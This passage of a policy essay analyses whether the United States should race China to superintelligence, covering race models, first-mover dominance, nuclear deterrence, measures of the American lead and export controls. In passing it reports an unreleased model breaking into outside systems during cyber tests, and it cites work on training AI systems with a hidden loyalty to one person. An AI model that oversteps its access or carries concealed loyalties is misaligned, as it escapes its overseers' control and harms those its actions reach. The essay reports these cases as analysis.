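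Abraham and colleagues do not vary the gap between the racers, but doing so is easy. If accelerating would raise a leader's chance of arriving first only from 90% to 95%, the gain would be 3 instead of 12, and even a modest danger would make the leader careful. This supports the view that a wide lead is safer, at least in how the leader itself behaves.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Patience can then help, because countries that stay careful may earn more from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose accelerating brings a benefit of 12 and the danger a harm of 10, so the temptation is 2. To remove it, careful development must earn about 0.22 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 8 more if the chance is 80%. A short window therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, because the countries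 have fewer rounds in which to benefit from it.

Industry leaders have described their position as a coordination game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with this exchange and examine what would make two companies stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If each learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes.

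Trust matters as much as speed of detection. If each company thinks its rival is quite likely to be one that never stops, both always race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or never. Speeding up detection can make things worse at first, because each company may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This problem goes away once detection is so fast that neither company gains by waiting.

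A close race is dangerous mainly when a small cut in safety can win it and neither side can respond in time. The case for a wide lead is strongest under those conditions. It is weaker if the follower is desperate but capable, or if evenly matched competitors can observe each other's work and stop together.

### Does safety cost speed?

All of these arguments depend on some conflict between safety and speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a willingness to give up some safety as part of racing, which makes racing dangerous almost by definition. Whether developers actually have to trade safety for speed is an empirical question.

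Safety precautions often slow a developer down. Chips that run safety experiments cannot train a more capable model at the same time, and a company that waits for test results releases its model later. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing to make joint safety research with China harder. But some precautions do not slow a developer down, because customers want AI that follows instructions and does not delete their files. In the basic model, if teams could reach a safety level of 0.5 without losing any time, they would have no reason to go lower, and even a tied race would have a 50% chance of disaster instead of 100%. Abraham and colleagues add that hurrying could cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would slow down the developer that hurried.

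*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), tries to estimate how large the conflict is. In the paper's model, three equal laboratories decide how much compute to devote to making AI more capable, while safety research makes each later stage less dangerous. If they race, they go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow the common speed rule that is best for the three together, the same progress takes 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

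The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, so those figures are not forecasts. The benefit of delay also depends on safety researchers learning something useful each month. If they learned nothing, going slower could mean spending longer with dangerous systems.

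The comparison is still useful because it separates the effect of extra time from the effect of extra safety work. In this model, the extra months reduce the risk far more than the extra compute for safety does. If every laboratory had to use a quarter of its compute for safety, five times the assumed normal share, but could otherwise keep racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

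The laboratories race partly to win customers and partly because each ignores the harm it could do to the others. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to competition for customers, averaging two methods of calculation. That estimate assumes racing has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, the share falls to about 44%. Ending commercial rivalry would therefore leave a substantial part of the added risk.

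Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace that is best for them collectively if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. They would always be level, but none would have a reason to hurry because none could get ahead. In the basic model, by contrast, a tie is the worst case because a laboratory can win everything with the slightest cut in safety. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and would also give foreign rivals the same knowledge.

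### Is the danger shared?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally and that every team knows this. Other models treat the danger differently. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, only the developers who ignore safety bear the risk. Changing this assumption greatly changes the results in the two-team example with *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2.

| Assumption | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
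|---|---|---|
| A disaster hurts both teams, and both know it | 0.4 | 60% |
| A disaster hurts only the team that causes it | 0.7 | 30% |
| A disaster hurts both, but the follower does not believe in the danger | 0.2 | 80% |

If the leader's accident would also hurt the follower, the follower has less to lose by overtaking. This explains the second row, which may be surprising because people usually expect a shared danger to encourage care. If the accident would hurt only the leader, the follower gets 0.5 by staying behind, whatever happens to the leader's AI, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.7 before the follower would rather overtake. Stafford and colleagues make a similar point about their model, in which a state facing a shared danger may act early to stop its rival from doing something reckless. They find that their main results hold even without that motive.

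In the third row, the follower sees no reason to take precautions, so the leader can take only as many as its lead allows. A rival that does not believe in the danger is as harmful here as one with maximum enmity. Persuading Chinese developers that the danger is real could therefore make American ones safer too, even if it did not improve relations between the two governments.

### How laboratories treat a less careful rival

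Companies' safety rules can depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, says that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than its rival. Similarly, the leader in the basic model lowers its precautions when the follower does, but keeps them somewhat higher.

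The promise about overall risk does constrain companies, but less than it seems to. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little to the total risk, and each company in turn could use that reasoning to relax its own rules.

In February, Anthropic (2026) went further and dropped a pledge to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, Shapero (2026) quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

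This is direct evidence that competition affects what a company is willing to promise, though competition may also be a convenient excuse. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The argument also goes further than Gan's results support. In that model, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals partly slow down too, so one laboratory's restraint has some effect, though much less than a common rule would.

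GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing precautions, although it now presents some stricter measures, such as very high security against theft, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's precautions if they were more effective and cost about the same. That could start a race to the top, but only for precautions that are cheap enough, whereas the models are about expensive ones.

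There is less evidence on whether competition has shortened testing. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Fortune (2025) covered criticism that OpenAI had also made it voluntary to test whether its models could spread disinformation. The race models would predict both changes. But OpenAI was automating some of its tests at the time, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily less thorough, and neither report shows that competition caused the changes.

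However, a company in a close race can still stop, at least for one project and after a visible failure. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Stopping is harder before anything has gone wrong, when a competitor can still say that the danger is imaginary.

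In late September, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much by going faster.

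## Would the first to arrive gain lasting dominance?

The better it is to arrive first rather than second, the more safety a government will give up to win. In Abraham and colleagues' example, both countries accelerated when first place was worth 100 and second place 40. If second place were worth 60, the gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 8, less than the loss of 10 from the added danger, so neither country would have reason to accelerate. People who favour racing tend to think second place would be worth very little, because the winner would have a decisive strategic advantage.

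*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which the leader could at some point neutralise any adversary quickly, with little loss to itself, and then keep its position indefinitely. This would require a small lead to grow into a large one, the large lead to bring military power, and the leader to be willing to use that power.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China when AI takes over research and makes it ten times as fast. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. China's research then speeds up too, so the gap stops growing, but China is now five years' worth of inventions behind instead of six months' worth.

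| Lead | Research 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| 24 months | 4 years | 20 years | 100 years |

Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. If research ran ten times as fast, a country would need a head start of two or three years to open a gap that size, and at fifty times as fast it would need six months. This roughly matches *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, which says that a lead of one to three years would give complete dominance and that "mere months" might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid. METR put Anthropic's recent pace at about twice its earlier one, still well below a tenfold speedup.

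The table also assumes that weapons research speeds up as much as AI research does. That is doubtful, because researchers can test a new training method on computers their laboratory already owns, but they have to test a new submarine detector at sea. However, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expect technology in general to advance about ten times as fast, with a century's worth of progress in a decade, if nobody agrees to slow down.

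### What could keep the lead small

A country slightly behind in AI may be much less vulnerable than one far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. An army with level 30 AI might crush one with level 15 AI but not one with level 29 AI. If so, to gain dominance the leader has to stay well ahead long enough to exploit its lead, and rivals have several ways to prevent that.

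Theft is the quickest way for a rival to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which level 5 would keep out the best-resourced state spies. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to level 4. Aschenbrenner also warns that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first if it took fewer precautions.

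A thief still needs computers to run the stolen model. Kahl estimates that Chinese companies have about a seventh as much compute as American ones, so they could run about a seventh as many copies. Scarce hardware therefore protects a lead even if the model is stolen, although it also slows the leader down.

Rivals can also catch up legally. Each new advance may be harder to make than the last, while a follower already knows what works and can train its models on the output of the leader's. Better algorithms might overcome these diminishing returns if each generation of AI sped up research by more than further improvements got harder to find, but nobody knows whether it would.

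A country also has to build the weapons its AI designs. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. An army would still need factories, production lines and new ways of fighting, and each involves thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends at least as much on its politics as on its models.

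Aschenbrenner's first answer is that robots could build more robots until the leader's factories turned out billions of drones. That would be formidable, but it would take years, and rivals could watch it happen. His second answer is that the first superintelligences might not need factories, because they could hack a rival's armed forces and shut them down. Fearon takes the hacking scenario more seriously. He accepts that a country able to find every flaw in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications could gain a great deal in the short run, though he does not know whether that is realistic.

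Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls the systems that provide it. If speeding up widened a country's lead but ended in a loss of control, nobody could use that lead.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Even a huge lead might not let the United States dominate China, because China could still destroy American cities. Fearon thinks people underestimate how much nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a war between them. Nuclear powers compete by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet American superiority has not made it give up its nuclear weapons.

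Lasting dominance depends on whether rivals keep a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could eliminate that ability. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles, and swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would have built thousands of interceptors for each missile that still launched.

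Submarines are the hardest targets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained that seawater blocks radar and that modern submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite pictures of wakes. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for much of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

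An example with invented numbers shows why "all at once" matters. Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an American strike has a 99% chance of destroying any given launcher. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. If a missile defence has a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile, the chance that none gets through rises to about 90%. A defence that is far from perfect can therefore make a first strike much more tempting, which is a point in Aschenbrenner's favour. But a president would still be accepting about a one-in-ten chance of losing one or more cities. The example also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', when in practice one good decoy might save dozens.

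Fearon's best argument is that nobody could know these percentages. A country cannot rehearse an attack on another's entire nuclear force, so an AI would have to estimate the odds from simulations that rely on many guesses. The AI also could not predict a choice that the other side makes by a secret coin toss.

He is even more doubtful about a leak-proof defence. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and there are other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. A desperate government could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Missiles alone would be very hard to stop. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post on the same dispute, says that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile from space would take more than 1,600 interceptors, because most of them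 would be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missile launched.

A country leading in AI might instead try to block the order to retaliate. This would be difficult because the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. Outsiders know least about these networks, and even a short delay could give the attacker time to find more launchers.

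*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case against Fearon, and it doesn't assume any miraculous technology. Pimpale argues that deterrence has survived because defeating it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. By the mid-2030s, AI might do most of the design and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. A country with a large AI lead could then afford radar satellites to watch the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

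The direction of this argument is convincing, but its numbers are less so. Pimpale expects costs to fall about tenfold, but illustrates the effect with an interceptor that falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to the cost of the missile. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and overheads make up between a half and just over two-thirds of spending. Even if both were free, rockets would be only two or three times cheaper, and the rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Some parts could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But decoys would get cheaper too, especially if China had good AI of its own.

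Much therefore depends on whether the leader advances faster than its rivals adapt. China can add warheads and hide them better if the change takes ten years, but its forces could be vulnerable for a time if it takes ten months. Winter-Levy and his co-author, Nikita Lalwani, think governments should take that possibility seriously, though they expect testing and military bureaucracy to slow the attacker as well. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give countries more time. China could use that time because it has its own AI industry. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers probably could not, and might come to depend on the leader even without a war.

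Strategists also disagree about how much damage a government would accept. Many academics think a strike that missed a tenth of an enemy's weapons would be pointless, since a tenth is enough to wreck a country. But US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could give the United States more leverage over China well before the United States could disarm China.

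Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle such questions in advance. Humans trying to work out how a superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A threat can be likely even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't help a government plan. Fearon adds that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing to get it would make little sense, because no one could trust even their own government with such power.

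Fearon has the stronger argument about China for the next few years. His case is weakest if AI suddenly becomes much better at cyberattacks or at manipulating leaders, and he admits that he does not know what could be done about such manipulation.

### Then what?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen grants that the United States could beat China to AGI by a year or two and asks, "Then what?" China would see that AGI was possible and start a crash programme. While ahead, the United States could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, or sell China the technology to buy it off. Or it could have a year of very fast growth before China caught up. Branwen wants supporters of racing to say which of these they would choose and why a real government would go through with it. Asking the AGIs for a plan would not help if the government would refuse to carry out any plan they could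 offer.

History gives some reason for doubt. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union could build up its arsenal, which might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but was never going to happen. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States did not attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and that it lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger. He argues that there is little point in racing for an advantage if the United States would not use it.

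A supporter of racing can reply that the aim is to keep China from dominating, so a year in which the United States led and nothing happened would count as success. This is a good reply if China would use a year's lead more ruthlessly than the United States would. It fails if a year's lead is too short for either country to use, because China would not have dominated even if it had arrived first.

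Marsh lists four ways out of a race, but none is a good answer to Branwen. One is for the United States to impose its will on China, but it would have to overcome China's nuclear weapons or persuade China that it could. Another is to hand control to AI. Marsh notes that this might make dominance much easier to achieve, so a government that was struggling to win would be tempted to do it early. The third is escalation by China, and the fourth is a late deal, which the two countries would have to negotiate when each had most to fear from the other.

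Among those who favor racing, Aschenbrenner gives the fullest answer. The alliance of democracies he proposes would offer the rest of the world a share of AI's peaceful benefits and enforce safety rules on it. He compares this to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which he calls the only path "that's been shown to work". He does not think an earlier treaty would last, because either side could break out of it and win within months.

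This is a real plan, and it is better than enjoying a year of growth. In effect, the United States would negotiate a late deal from strength, so the plan's success depends on how strong it is. China could refuse any terms that threatened its vital interests if Fearon is right. If Aschenbrenner is right that the leader could disarm a nuclear power, China would have strong reason to attack before the United States made its offer. The plan works best if the American lead is large enough to make China want a deal, but not so large that China becomes desperate enough to attack first.

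The nuclear comparison also supports him less than he suggests. The United States did not keep its main rivals from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for almost twenty years when it and the United States backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and China also had the bomb by then. The treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. A similar system for AI might keep North Korea from getting superintelligence, but China would probably have to help run the system.

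### Who would rule the winner?

The automated police and soldiers that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictatorship would also obey an American president. Courts and Congress can restrain a president largely because officials and military officers may refuse illegal orders. A government that automated those jobs would remove that protection without repealing any law. The framers of the American constitution, in which Aschenbrenner places his trust, assumed that a government would need many people to carry out its orders.

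The danger could also come from people other than the president. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a company head or a military officer could train AI systems with a hidden loyalty to one person. Those systems might then do ordinary work across the government for years. Marsh thinks the United States is "structurally fairly coup-resistant" and worries more about laboratory leaders acting in secret. The distinction between these threats may not last long, because the heads of a single national project would have both a laboratory's secrecy and a state's powers.

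A monopoly makes this worse. When several companies have models of similar quality, each can examine the others' work for hidden loyalties, and a would-be usurper faces rivals with comparable tools. A wide lead for one project removes those rivals at home as well as abroad. *AI 2027* presents two likely results of a race, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

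Supporters of racing can answer that the United States could spread this power by giving Congress, the courts and several agencies access to the best models. This would help a lot if the government did it before the lead became decisive. But each additional person with access is someone Chinese spies could recruit, so the pressure to win gives the government a reason to restrict access.

### What would show that dominance is near?

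The dispute is partly about facts that governments could watch.

| What to watch | Dominance is closer if | Dominance is further off if |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between American and Chinese models | It widens once AI does most AI research | It stays at a few months |
| Security at the leading laboratories | They can keep out the best state spies | Rivals keep obtaining their models or methods |
| The cost of military hardware | Interceptors become cheaper than missiles in one country only | Costs fall slowly, or in both countries |
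| Surveillance of the oceans | Radar satellites and underwater drones cover most patrol areas | Submarines get quieter and decoys multiply |
| China's nuclear forces | They change little | China adds launchers, decoys and new ways to deliver a bomb |

The first of these may be the most informative. If the gap did not widen even after AI had taken over research, that would undermine the whole argument for dominance. A widening gap would be weaker evidence in favor of the argument, because a country can be far ahead in AI models and still be unable to find its rival's submarines.

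Rivals would not see some of the most important changes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. Winter-Levy argues that China would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors, but not if American software suddenly got much better at interpreting data the United States already collected.

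The visible changes are also slow. According to Pimpale, the first satellite in the planned American radar constellation will not launch until 2028. The Trump administration allowed three years to build Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that estimate generous. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, neither system will be ready. Any dominance gained within months of that date would have to come through software, where rivals would find it hardest to see.

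## How large is the American lead, and is China racing?

In 2026 the best publicly released Chinese models were roughly two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test and the date. China was much further behind in chips. Its aims are harder to judge, because a government that wants superintelligence but lacks the chips to build it can look much like one that doesn't want it.

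### The lead in months

One way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

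A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Moonshot had already released the model in October, so at launch it was at most 60 days behind. If a company releases a major model every six months and is always two months behind on release day, its lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. People can therefore make the American lead look small or large by choosing when to measure it.

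The choice of test matters even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each test problem's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and hacking. It assumed that a model with ability *θ* solves a problem of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)), which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a problem, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the problems on which DeepSeek V4 had an even chance.

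GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both solved 96% of the problems on one public mathematics contest, but on a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. Answers to public tests can leak into training data, and a company can choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate is therefore the better guide to general ability, even though it comes from a government with an interest in the answer. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8–10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

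A published lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, whereas the lead is the time the follower still needs to catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data and found that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, a gap of about 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. But open models had been doubling theirs every 3.9 months, so at that pace they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. If American companies are now speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic, the lead could instead be longer than the published lag.

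Epoch AI also puts open models about four months behind on average since January 2026. These comparisons are only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because some Chinese models are closed. Bloomberg reports that Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, its November 2026 flagship, which the company claims rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the claim is right, comparisons of open-weight models overstate the American lead.

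The gap also varies by skill. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The American models also turned about half of a set of browser flaws into attacks that take over a target, while Kimi K3 turned none. But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor, released in October, matched an American model from June on three new simulated networks.

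| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 2 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed models, average since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open with closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Open with closed models on hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
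| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the difference in scores had averaged 10–15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June. By October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures are hard to interpret because two models that both score above 95% on a test must have a small gap on it, even if they differ greatly on harder work.

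### Models nobody outside can test

Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes its own one month before release. If the releases are two months apart, the American model was finished four months earlier than the Chinese one. If Chinese developers held their models back for longer than American ones did, the real gap would be smaller than the public one.

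American companies certainly use models before they release them. The OpenAI model that got into outside systems in the summer of 2026, for example, was unreleased. The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models would matter most in an intelligence explosion, because a company can use its best model for research without ever selling it. Public benchmarks alone therefore can't show whether the United States could keep its lead through a six-month pause.

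### The lead in chips

Kahl estimates that American firms control about seven times as much compute as Chinese firms. The real ratio is probably smaller, because counting by owner misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody has a reliable count of chips smuggled into China.

The gap in production is wider still. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions, and its best chips were more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei had also reportedly obtained many of its processors from the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC through an intermediary, so factories in China could make fewer than Huawei's output suggested.

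Chinese companies have kept their models close to American ones with far fewer chips, partly by designing them to be efficient. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training their models on the output of American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this.

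Neither method helps as much with serving a model to millions of customers or running many copies of it as researchers. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that long-term competition between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment. He also expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. If he is right, a company without enough chips to serve customers will eventually be short of money for research too. The gap between American and Chinese models could then widen even if Chinese researchers are just as good.

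### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's official plans are mostly about industry. The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the country's core AI industry by 2030. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 called for adoption of AI devices and agents to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders in April 2025 that AI policy should stress self-reliance and practical applications. He added that AI brought risks the country had never faced. China's message at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai was similar. According to an editor's note in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), China spoke there of AI strengthening every industry and narrowing the digital divide for poorer countries.

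The founders of Chinese AI companies sound more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a first step towards superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu was speaking at his own company's cloud conference, so he had commercial reasons to talk about superintelligence, just as American executives have commercial reasons to talk about China. But Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

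Some Chinese experts also take the danger seriously. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed an international call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it could be built safely and with public support. By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were both expressing concern about the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). These are signs that the idea of superintelligence has become respectable in China, since people do not usually call for a ban on something they consider science fiction. They are equally compatible with a future race or agreement.

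China's conduct is better evidence of whether it is racing than speeches are. Moonshot published the weights of its best model within weeks of releasing it, which let every rival study and use it. A state that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to allow that. However, giving models away is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and Chinese companies might stop once they were ahead. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed could be an early example, though it could equally be an attempt to make money.

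The evidence is consistent with several Chinese companies trying to build AGI while the government mainly wants AI used throughout the economy and a chip supply that Washington cannot cut off. That is much less than the state-run "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman described in 2017. But it still casts doubt on the idea that China would stop if the United States did, because Moonshot and Alibaba would probably continue, though perhaps more slowly.

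The Chinese government could also change course quickly, since it has great influence over the country's AI companies and could direct them to share their chips. If it pooled China's scattered compute in a single project, or if the leading laboratories all stopped publishing at once, that would be much stronger evidence that China is racing than anything Xi has said.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

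The United States began its broad export controls in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them, says they aim to limit China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make the advanced chips that matter for military advantage.

The first version of the chip controls restricted only chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap and extended the controls to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated.

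In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them working. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, says the purpose was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry. A January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, required chip factories abroad to check more carefully whom they were making chips for. The Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that month, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

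The Trump administration then changed direction more than once. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and in July it reversed the decision. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

The United States tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes such moves before meeting Chinese leaders. It adds that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

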